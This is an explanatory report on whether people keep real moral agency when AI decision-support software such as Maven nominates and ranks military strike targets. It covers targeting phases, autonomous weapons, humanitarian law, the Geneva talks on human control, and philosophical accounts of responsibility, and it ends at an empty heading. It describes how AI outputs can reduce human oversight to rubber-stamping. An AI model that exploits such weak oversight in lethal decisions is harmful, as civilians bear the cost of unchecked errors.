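# Human moral agency in AI-supported military decisions

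## How do AI systems take part in military targeting decisions?

Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) software that searches intelligence data for possible targets, ranks them and recommends strikes. A commander or operator makes the final decision to approve or reject each recommendation. But a person can approve every strike in a campaign without having a real chance to judge any of them, for instance because the software had already narrowed the choice or because the next recommendation was waiting. Nadibaidze states in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that having a human present does not guarantee that the human exercises much judgement.

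Scholars disagree about how seriously AI targeting systems threaten human moral agency. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that the systems' speed, opacity and apparent authority gradually take away what people need to decide as moral agents, meaning people who recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what they do. Others reply that people can keep control by deciding earlier, spreading the work across an organisation, or improving design and training. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a military gets from a mass of data to a strike and what the software does along the way.

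### From a search to a strike

Military staff organise targeting as a cycle of steps, from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect.

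Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire on a city, and the enemy may be storing rockets in a repair garage on the edge of a town. The garage is invented, but Blanchard and Bruun describe everything the software does in this example as a current or likely use.

People do nearly all the work of the first phase. Commanders decide that the campaign should cut the supply of rockets, which makes storage sites worth looking for. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support at this level is still more an aspiration than a practice, although computer wargames may influence the goals indirectly.

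Software does much more in the second phase. It goes through satellite images, drone video and other data and flags the garage because the lorries that call there at night behave much like those at depots the army has confirmed. It may place the garage seventh on a list of forty sites, estimate the likely damage to the houses around it and suggest a munition. An analyst looks at the file and perhaps asks for another drone flight, and a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, decides whether the garage goes on the target list. Programs also make this kind of inference about people, and can mark a man as a possible target because his daily habits correlate with those of other suspects.

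The third phase is the strike. Software tracks the garage, signals that the lorries have come back and compares the weapons within reach. A commander approves the attack and a crew fires. Software can also track people. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert its operators when someone they have already chosen as a target arrives at a given place. In the fourth phase, software compares images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage, and an officer decides whether to attack again.

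When militaries say that a human decides, they usually mean the approval in the third phase. But the garage came up for the commander's approval because a program had ranked it above other sites, and possibly nobody looked at the sites it ranked low or missed. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three phases. They also warn against taking the order too literally, since the phases overlap, repeat and sometimes happen at once.

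The garage is a planned target, and attacking it is what armed forces call deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target beforehand, build a file on it and schedule the attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations or that staff identified too late to plan for. If a drone spots a rocket launcher leaving the garage, the army has to identify it, check its surroundings and hit it before it disappears, so the second and third phases shrink to minutes. Ukrainian forces use programs such as Kropyva and GIS Arta for this. According to Nadibaidze, these programs combine radar data, drone footage and other sources and send the positions of Russian units to Ukrainian artillery in real time. An officer who handles a dynamic target has a thinner file and fewer colleagues to consult, so more depends on what the software shows.

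### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

All the software in the garage example consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and give a person information, rankings or recommendations, while the person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun divide what such systems can do into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, forecasting where enemy troops will move) and prescribing (nominating a target or proposing a course of action). One system may do any or all of these.

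Militaries used decision-support systems for decades before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed rule, so it returns the same answer for the same input, and an officer can check the calculation. Newer systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard for anyone to follow, a problem known as opacity. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also question the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which is disputed. They keep the term only because it is widely used, and this report uses it with the same reservation.

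An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) excludes remotely operated drones whose operators make all the decisions about targets and force. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon works only in the third phase of the cycle, where it carries out a general decision that people made in advance, such as "attack radars of this type in this area". A decision-support system can work in every phase, and its user makes the particular decision to attack this garage on this night. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter therefore attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads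 to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm in practice, partly because one machine can fall on either side of it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Switching modes turns something close to a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. The distinction also depends on the user being able to challenge, correct or disregard what the software presents. If an operator sees only the options that a program has selected, cannot check them and approves nearly all of them, the program's mistakes will lead to strikes almost as reliably as an autonomous weapon's would. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that policy should focus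 less on categories of machine and more on when and how people interact with a system over the whole cycle.

Military writers classify human control over these systems by the person's place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can override it. With a human off the loop, nobody can approve or override the system's actions once it is running. A Patriot missile system in manual mode has its operator in the loop. In auto-fire mode, a crew that watches the system and can stop it is on the loop. A weapon that flies beyond radio contact and picks its own target is off the loop. Decision-support systems keep a human in the loop by definition, which is why militaries present them as the cautious option. But these terms refer only to whether a person can or must intervene. Wood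 (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends some uses of off-the-loop weapons but concedes that an operator may have to press the button for each shot without understanding the situation or the machine well enough to control anything.

### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven, the best-documented example of such software, in April 2017 to analyse the large volume of video its drones were collecting. Its official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview about the project's history with the reporter Katrina Manson, who published a book on it in 2026. General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it from day to day. According to Manson, Cukor was motivated by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where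 improvised bombs were the main cause of American deaths and he could not get basic records of the bombs in usable form. He wanted to give AI directly to the people who run operations, bypassing the separate intelligence branch.

The project began with computer vision, software that learns from labelled examples to pick out objects such as vehicles or buildings in images. It later produced the Maven Smart System, an interface that combines many kinds of data and, as Nadibaidze describes it, highlights potential targets based on Maven's analysis. The garage in the example above would appear on this screen. Manson reports that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations by region or function) now uses the system, and that it supported the 2026 strikes on Iran. The military has confirmed that it used a variety of AI tools against Iran but has not named Maven, so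 the claim that Maven was used there rests on Manson's reporting. The system now also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can summarise reports and answer questions in ordinary prose. Manson identifies the model as Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons.

When Frank Whitworth headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was then running Maven, he called the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". He was right by the definitions above, since Maven is a decision-support system and a person approves the strike. But his description doesn't specify how much of the judging that person does.

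### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to a strike whatever software helped to prepare it. Its most important duties for targeting are distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Attackers may not strike a garage that repairs only school buses, for example. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. If a family lives above a garage that is a military target, software can estimate how many people are at home, but no formula can weigh their deaths against the military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible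 to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller munition or a time when the family is out, and calling off the strike if the facts change.

These duties fall on states and people. Blanchard and Bruun see over-reliance as the legal difficulty with decision-support systems, because someone who ought to be making these assessments ends up passively approving the software's. A commander who adopts a damage estimate with no idea how the program produced it may be in that position, though commanders have always relied on estimates that other people prepared.

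### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which most people now use for an adequate human role, came out of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Wood traces it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 Moyes urged the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and to build the effort around "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "meaningful" was essential to the demand because even a person who merely presses a button has some control. But Article 36 did not explain in any detail what would make control meaningful, and five years later the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven still complained that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of it. Wood objects that some versions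 of the requirement amount to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons, because they require a person to supervise weapons whose purpose is to work unsupervised.

Governments took up the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group came to prefer another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A version of it was already in the group's November 2024 draft, which would prohibit the use of weapons that operate without such judgment and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Wood thinks the phrase likely changed because some states felt the older one had become too political, and he sees the newer one as a continuation of the same idea.

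The change may still matter because Moyes had asked for control over individual attacks, whereas a "context-appropriate" standard lets the amount and timing of control vary with circumstances. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists among the questions for states in 2025 whether the phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects and engages a target. If it does, an officer who sets the area, time limit and type of target beforehand has met the standard even if nobody watches the attack.

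The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week and described a requirement of control and human judgement, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. In March 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots still used the older wording, calling for "meaningful human control" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and News' *UN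 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments left open whether it will be binding.

Nadibaidze explains that decision-support systems such as Maven are not a formal topic of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, a human makes the targeting decisions that they inform. Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add these systems to the existing talks, open a separate process or take no specific approach. They find that the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and they expect the choice to depend on political appetite.

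## What does moral agency require of someone who approves a strike?

Diplomats who ask for "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" control must assume something about what makes a decision a person's own. Philosophers were arguing about that long before autonomous weapons became an issue, usually with everyday cases such as drivers, dancers and addicts. Several writers on military AI rely on a theory from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their idea of control over weapons on this theory. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, uses it to list what the operator of an AI-supported weapon would need.

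### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act only if they had "guidance control" over it, meaning that the act came from their own decision process and that the process responds to reasons. Guidance control is different from the power to do something else. Fischer (2010) illustrates the difference in *Precis of My Way* with a driver who steers right, unaware that faulty steering would have taken the car right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have gone left, but he steered right for his own reasons, as he would have in a working car, and Fischer thinks that is enough control for responsibility.

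An officer might study the file on an ammunition store, judge a strike justified and approve it, not knowing that headquarters would have destroyed the store even if she had refused. The decision would still be hers. Her situation would be different if she knew. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, describe a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where the boat goes. An officer who learns that her refusals change nothing may become passive in the same way, still approving strikes but no longer weighing the files.

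To respond to reasons, a person has to recognise them and be able to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. A soldier who freezes when he should call off an attack has the same problem.

A person need not respond to every good reason to be responsible, or nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. If she would also stop for larger sums and for other weighty reasons, she responds to reasons in a sane pattern, even if she goes on dancing after hearing that her mother is hurt. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something is wrong with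 how she decides. Similarly, a commander responds to a coherent range of reasons if he or she would cancel a strike on seeing children in the yard, and also on seeing an ambulance or learning that the intelligence was a week old. A commander who would cancel only if the software withdrew its recommendation, whatever the drone video showed, does not respond to a coherent range of reasons.

Matilda's case also shows why a high approval rate proves little by itself. A commander who has approved all of a hundred strikes may have guidance control if every strike was sound and he would have refused a bad one. Determining whether he has it would require knowing what he would have done with different files.

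Fischer and Ravizza require fairly little for moral responsibility. The philosopher Alfred Mele gave them the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house caught fire. They answer that Fred is responsible for staying at home because his fear is strong but not irresistible, though they would not blame him for it. By that standard, an officer could be responsible for approving a strike even if very few reasons would have stopped her. Requiring careful judgement from her means requiring more than guidance control.

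The decision process must also belong to the person. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random procedure, so he is still responsible for the result. Someone under hypnosis follows a process that another person put in place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count subliminal persuasion and "strong nudging" as similar influences. A commander who studies a program's error rate and decides to follow its ranking for a week is like the person who tosses the coin. The case is less clear if the designers of his screen made approval take one click and refusal require a written justification. Unlike someone under hypnosis, he can see how the screen works, but somebody else built part of the process to make approval easier.

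It is also unclear where an officer's decision process ends. To test for guidance control, one holds the process fixed and asks what the person would have done if the reasons had been different. Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases of the same process, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's account finds no principled rule for telling one process from another. This hardly matters for Matilda, but it matters a good deal for an officer using targeting software. If the process is only her own reading of the screen, the test is whether she would notice a mistake. If the process includes the software, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose for autonomous systems, the officer and software together may respond well to the facts while she responds to very few of them. The narrower definition of the process seems right for moral agency, which is a capacity of persons.

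### Taking responsibility among other people

People come to own their way of deciding by growing up among others. According to Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, moral education gradually teaches a person that his choices affect the world and that he is a fair target for other people's moral reactions to them. A boy who breaks a window learns both lessons when the neighbour complains to him, and a young lieutenant learns them again when an investigator makes him explain why he fired on a car. An operator who thinks of himself as a relay between the computer and the missile may never have learnt to see his approval of strikes in this way.

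Critics object that, on this view, people could escape responsibility by failing to see themselves as responsible, even though others often blame them for exactly that failure. The objection is strong in a command post, where anyone who sincerely believed that "the system flagged it" relieved them of responsibility would be excused. A defender could reply that adults take responsibility for a whole way of deciding and cannot withdraw it for a particular strike. But if judging with the software is a new way of deciding, an officer may have to take responsibility for it anew, and it is hard to see how she could do so without training on what the software does.

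### Causation, knowledge and pressure

Fischer accepts that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person helped cause the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to choose.

Causation is usually the easiest to establish for the person who approves a strike, because the crew would not fire without the approval. It is harder to establish for a contractor who labelled images for the software two years earlier. According to the encyclopedia's account, it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided. Fischer would dispute this in the case of the car.

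The knowledge requirement is more difficult. Judges in several American states have used software that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again, and a 2016 investigation found that they did not fully understand how it calculated the scores, partly because the method was proprietary. The judges knew what a prison sentence does to a person but not how much weight the score deserved. Similarly, an officer may know what a bomb will do to a house without knowing that her targeting program counts any lorry that parks there at night as a sign of weapons. Philosophers disagree about how much she must know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes debates over whether blame requires awareness that one is doing wrong, and whether people are responsible for consequences they did not foresee.

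Ignorance does not always excuse an officer who approves a strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before the flight, he ought to check, or have someone check for him, whether the cockpit will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision even if he could not prevent it once it was imminent. By the same reasoning, the officer should ask before her shift how the software performed in tests. Like the pilot, she depends on engineers and inspectors for the answer, and they may not have done their jobs properly.

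The remaining condition is freedom from pressure, which Schwarz describes as the absence of duress and undue influence. Duress is easy enough to recognise. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, gives the case of a soldier who shoots a civilian on orders while someone holds a gun to her head. Undue influence is harder to define in an army, where people work under orders all day but can still think about an ordinary order. If a colonel asks every morning why the approval rate has fallen, his officers can resist, but doing so will harm their careers to some degree. Whether the influence is undue probably depends on how serious that harm is.

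### Refraining from killing

The political philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus argues that human agency in war includes being able to refuse to kill. He uses this argument against autonomous weapons in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). He notes that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy even when ordered to, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected a person will attack, and nobody can revise the decision at that point. He focuses on soldiers who hold back out of pity, empathy or mercy. For example, a sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy cook he has in his sights, but may decide to let him finish hanging out the washing.

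One objection Leveringhaus raises to his own argument is that enemy combatants have no moral right not to be killed by their opponents, so it may seem odd to regret that a weapon won't spare them. He answers that morality involves more than rights, and that killing can be permissible without being desirable.

Another objection is that technology removed most of the occasions for mercy long ago. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people they hit. Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still had to decide whether to release the bomb. He concedes, though, that a person who supervises an automatic weapon may have almost no chance to override it, and that many accepted weapons may then be more troubling than people assume. The concession also matters for decision-support systems, even though they leave a person who can refuse, because someone who sees only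 coordinates labelled "command post" has much less reason to feel mercy than someone who sees a man with his washing.

He also accepts that sparing an enemy is not a strict duty, so saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency. He therefore requires a strong justification for using autonomous weapons but does not rule them out.

Fischer thinks that a person can be responsible without the power to do otherwise. He is mostly concerned with the person who acts, and Leveringhaus with the person who may be killed, so their views conflict less than they may seem to. We should judge the officer by whether she was ready to hold back if she saw reason to, even if headquarters would have gone ahead without her. But her mercy can save the man in the building only if her refusal stops the strike.

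### Agency, responsibility, accountability and the feeling of control

Debates about AI in war often confuse moral agency, responsibility, accountability and sense of agency, though a single strike can involve some of these without the others. Moral agency is a capacity. Erskine describes moral agents as able to deliberate, to reflect on their actions and the likely outcomes, to evaluate their reasons and to act on the result. Most adults have this capacity, but small children do not. Responsibility is a relation between a person and a particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* defines it as the relation that makes it proper for others to hold the person accountable for the act, and distinguishes it from merely causing something. Accountability means having to answer to others and face sanctions, and an army can assign it by regulation. Sense of agency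 is the feeling of being the author of an act.

Suppose a captain approves a strike based on a file that an analyst has falsified, and the strike kills a family. The captain is a moral agent, but if she could not have detected the forgery, she is probably not responsible for the deaths, and the analyst is. The colonel who commands the unit is accountable for what it did, even though he was asleep at the time. The crew member who fired the missile may feel for years that he killed the family, while the analyst may feel nothing.

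Someone who approves a strike may feel less responsible, or more in control, than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on computing observes that people who act through technology over long distances may feel less responsible for the consequences, but the distance does not make them less responsible. Similarly, a survey in which operators report feeling in control is weak evidence that they are.

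Erskine separates the capacities that make someone a moral agent from the freedom to use them in a given situation. A soldier with a gun to her head can still deliberate but has lost the opportunity to act on her judgement. An officer with ten seconds for each recommendation is in a similar position, and more time would help her. Someone whose moral judgement had decayed through years of accepting recommendations would need practice rather than more time. Exhaustion falls between the two cases because it removes the capacity temporarily. Schwarz claims both kinds of loss when she writes that AI weapons "close the spaces and limit the capacities" for moral agency, and each kind needs separate evidence.

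### Does a trained response count?

Soldiers train partly so that they can act before they have time to think. If moral agency always required conscious deliberation, it would exclude much of what a good infantryman does under fire. A sentry raises his rifle at a man who is carrying something long, sees that it is a crutch and lowers the rifle, all in about a second. He could not have listed his reasons at the time, but he would have kept his aim if the object had been a weapon, so his reaction depended on the morally relevant facts. Guidance control does not obviously exclude him, because although Fischer's standard example is ordinary practical reasoning, he uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way an action comes about.

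The sentry's past also counts in his favour. Philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have lost control by the time he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. The same idea can apply to good habits. If the sentry spent months working out what he would and would not shoot at, his quick response carries out decisions he made with care.

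Snellen (2023) presents an opposing argument, the "automaticity challenge". People who act from a character trait supposedly respond to certain situations automatically, so it is unclear how the trait differs from a mindless habit. If it is mere routine, it seems wrong to hold them responsible on that basis. Schwarz, drawing on the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey, makes the more practical objection that people who reason automatically overlook doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence, all of which someone deciding whether to kill must avoid.

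The argument from the past is also weaker than it looks. The drunk driver is responsible for the crash, but he was not exercising judgement when it happened, so philosophers have to trace his responsibility back to the drinking. The same reasoning would show that the sentry must answer for his shot, but not that he judged well, or at all, when he fired. Michael Bratman similarly objected to Fischer and Ravizza that such cases cannot show that a person's history matters when the person does respond to reasons at the time, and they conceded that the cases do not settle the question.

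A habit seems to express moral agency when it still responds to the facts in front of the person. The sentry meets this test because he looks at the man. An officer who approves recommendations quickly may have an equally well-trained response, but she looks at a label, a score and a picture that the software has chosen. If nobody tells her which of the strikes she approved hit the wrong house, practice will make her faster without making her better at spotting a bad recommendation. Some decisions may not suit habit at all. For example, she may never before have had to weigh the probable deaths of three civilians against the value of this particular target.

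### An officer with two minutes

A major on night duty sees a two-storey building on her screen. The software has nominated it as a command post and estimates that three civilians are inside. Two enemy commanders will probably leave soon, and she has two minutes to approve a strike. She acts as a moral agent, and responsibly, to the extent that she meets these conditions:

- She is able to recognise moral reasons and act on them tonight, in what may be her sixteenth hour on duty.
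- Her approval helps to bring about the strike, and she doesn't believe that refusing is pointless.
- She knows what the building is, who may be in it and what kinds of mistake the software makes.
- She would answer differently if the facts were different, for instance if the picture were two days old.
- She accepts this way of deciding as her own and expects to explain the decision to other people.
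- Nobody is threatening her or pressing her so hard that she cannot seriously consider refusing.
- She can hold back out of pity even if the law would let her strike.
- Two minutes are enough for her to use these abilities.

Whether she meets them depends heavily on what happened before the two minutes. Suppose she has watched the building for three days, has seen a family leave and return, and knows that the software tends to mistake internet cafés for command posts. She then needs the two minutes only to find out whether the family is home tonight. She can do that, and her quick answer will still be a judgement.

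Now suppose the building first appeared on her screen when the two minutes started. Her conscience is the same, nobody is threatening her, and she would refuse at once if she saw a child in the picture. She would probably pass Fischer and Ravizza's test for control, since some reasons would stop her. But she can respond only to what the software shows her, and she has no way to tell a sound nomination from a mistaken one. Her most defensible choice may be to refuse for lack of information, but then the two commanders would escape if the software was right.

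## Why might these systems leave too little room for moral agency?

Schwarz argues in her 2021 article that AI weapons rule out the conditions for moral agency because of how they work and what militaries want from them. The major's trouble with the unfamiliar building might instead be due to poor staff work, since three days of watching would have prepared her. But if Schwarz is right, conscientious officers will keep having only two minutes to decide about buildings they have never seen.

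In condensed form, her argument has seven premises:

1. Technology is not a neutral tool. What a weapon makes easy influences what its users do, what they aim for and how they justify it.
2. The operator of an AI weapon is one part of a network of people, sensors and software, and each part affects the decisions of the others.
3. To act as a moral agent, the operator must see herself as one, know enough to judge, and decide for herself.
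4. People who work with computers tend to reason automatically and to treat the machine as the expert (the cognitive limit).
5. Operators usually don't know what data the system learnt from or how it reached its output, so they cannot tell when to step in (the epistemic limit).
6. The system runs faster than a person can deliberate, and its output prompts her to act at once (the temporal limit).
7. Militaries want these systems for their speed and scale, so designers cannot remove the limits without defeating the purpose.

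She concludes that the conditions for human moral agency "cannot be ensured" with such weapons.

### Tools and assemblages

The means people have influence the ends they choose. An army that can find forty sites a night, for example, may come to think of forty strikes a night as normal. Schwarz finds it reasonable to treat a rifle or a tank as a tool that serves its user, who is responsible for what it does. But she rejects this view of autonomous weapons, and thinks most of the debate about them takes it for granted, including the work of ethicists who ask what an imaginary agent ought to do with a flame thrower.

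A defender of the tool view can accept all this. Cheap credit tempts people to overspend, but we still hold them responsible for their debts. Influence alone doesn't show that the operator has lost control, so the argument also depends on the claim about networks.

Schwarz takes her term for such a network, "cognitive assemblage", from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's *Cognitive assemblages* (2016). In a later lecture, *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2018), Hayles asks the reader to imagine taking notes on a tablet in a conference room in Dubai. The note-taker feels autonomous, though the city around her would fail without water purification, power grids and the computers that run them. Hayles describes her as a component in a network where people and machines both interpret information and pass it on. A targeting system fits the description well. A sensor records a lorry,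 a program labels it, a screen displays the label, and an officer reads the screen.

A person may decide much more in one such network than in another. Hayles's own examples of cognitive assemblages are poems that people wrote with computers. For "Taroko Gorge", Nick Montfort wrote a program that picks words at random, and she observes that he does not control the lines that scroll up the screen. For "Sea and Spar Between", he and the poet Stephanie Strickland chose words from Melville and Dickinson by ear, after long acquaintance with both, and most of their code only manages the display. Human judgement shapes "Sea and Spar Between" far more than "Taroko Gorge". It could likewise play a larger part in one targeting cell than in another with the same software. Schwarz therefore has to rely on the three limits to show that little judgement is left to the operator.

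### The three limits

Schwarz takes the idea of a cognitive limit mainly from a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). Sharkey contrasts the fast, automatic reasoning that people use to ride a bicycle with the slow, deliberative reasoning they need for decisions such as diplomatic ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2. Automatic reasoning starts first. People can override it, but deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

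Sharkey gives examples of how automatic reasoning could get someone killed. A hurried observer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. A man firing a gun may look hostile to anyone who doesn't notice the wolf that is after his goats. Automatic reasoning also makes people more inclined to accept suggestions, so if a computer has already proposed the man as a target, a hurried operator is likely to agree.

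Schwarz also cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's point that people can't see into each other's heads, so they make sense of each other by assuming there are reasons behind what others do. They extend this assumption to computers whose workings they can't see, and then tend to regard the machine as the expert and themselves as the novice. The assumption can be badly wrong. Schwarz mentions a program that told wolves from dogs by the background of the picture, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow. Experiments on how far people defer to machines give mixed results, so it is unclear how much this tendency limits moral agency.

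Schwarz explains the epistemic limit by comparing the program with a human commander. If a commander recommends a strike that puts people with darker skin at greater risk, the operator may know the commander's background and prejudices, and can challenge the recommendation. If a program recommends the same strike, the bias is in its training data, where the operator can't see it. Schwarz cites studies in which self-driving car software detected pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. An operator who hadn't heard of such a fault would not know which recommendations to question.

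The comparison makes armies look somewhat better than they are, because an operator often knows nothing about the colonel whose order reaches her from a distant headquarters. But she can at least ask him for his reasons, and he is capable of feeling ashamed of them.

The time limit is easiest to see in ship-defence systems such as Phalanx, which complete an engagement within seconds. Schwarz also describes a less obvious effect, in which systems that predict and recommend direct attention to the future and create a sense of urgency. An officer can think about a photograph of a building for an hour, but a prediction that two commanders will leave the building in ten minutes makes each minute spent thinking seem to risk losing the opportunity to strike.

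### Wiener's warning

Schwarz frames her article with the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His evidence was modest, namely that programs that learned to play draughts could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but argued that if they understand it only after the machine has finished, it is too late to prevent a disaster.

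Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough without information about when to use it. He compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The owner of an automated bottle factory could stop production on any day, yet he might go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. An officer who can reject every recommendation but has no information about which ones to reject is in the same position.

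Wiener's advice, unlike Schwarz's conclusion, suggests deliberating before a fast machine is started. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with the machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He didn't think this would be easy, and warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

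### Why the speed premise matters most

The argument depends most on its premise about speed and scale. Without it, the three limits would look like faults in current equipment, and a defence ministry could respond with clearer screens, better documentation and slower procedures. Schwarz never states the premise in one sentence, but she describes outpacing the enemy as the "main allure and logic" of AI-enabled systems. Two years later, in *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, she told a UK parliamentary committee that there is an "inherent tension" in trying to preserve moral control over systems intended to accelerate action.

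Some programmes fit this description. The US Army's ATLAS project, which gives ground vehicle crews lists of possible targets, aimed to make finding, identifying and engaging targets three times as fast as the manual process.

Scale can shorten deliberation even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose a headquarters has four officers who can each spend eight hours a day judging nominated targets. If analysts nominate eight targets a day, each target gets four hours of an officer's time. If software raises the number to 320, each gets six minutes, and the headquarters would need 160 officers to restore the four hours. A better display would help very little. The headquarters could ignore most of the nominations, but then it would lose the scale that the software provides.

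That last step can be challenged, because the headquarters might want better targets rather than more of them. The officers could take the eight highest-ranked targets of the 320 and spend four hours on each. Those eight would probably be better choices than the eight that analysts used to find by hand, so the software would still have been worth buying. But the software would have picked them, and nobody would have examined the other 312. Even with more time for each target, the officers would depend on a ranking they may not understand.

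The same goes for speed. If a program saves analysts a week of searching through video for the garage, the commander can study the file for an extra hour and still strike days earlier. But there is no spare time when a missile is incoming, and little when a rocket launcher is on the move. If the enemy also has fast software, commanders will be tempted to use every minute saved to strike sooner. The premise is therefore close to a technical fact for missile defence, but for planned targets it is a prediction about how armies behave under pressure. That prediction may well be correct, though commanders could choose to act differently.

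Militaries also have reasons other than speed for buying these systems. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, mentions the volume of battlefield data and the trouble that countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom have in recruiting soldiers. A force that wants software because it is short of people can keep operating at its old pace, but it will have fewer officers to look at each target.

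Speed does not explain opacity either, since a slow system could be just as opaque. Schwarz attributes opacity to complexity, because software for more open and changeable environments has to be more complex, which makes it harder to understand or predict. But time makes up for some opacity, because an officer who has no idea why a program flagged the garage can send a drone to look at it. Opacity therefore does the most harm when she has no time for any other check, which is another reason so much of the argument depends on speed.

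### Does the argument show that agency is impossible?

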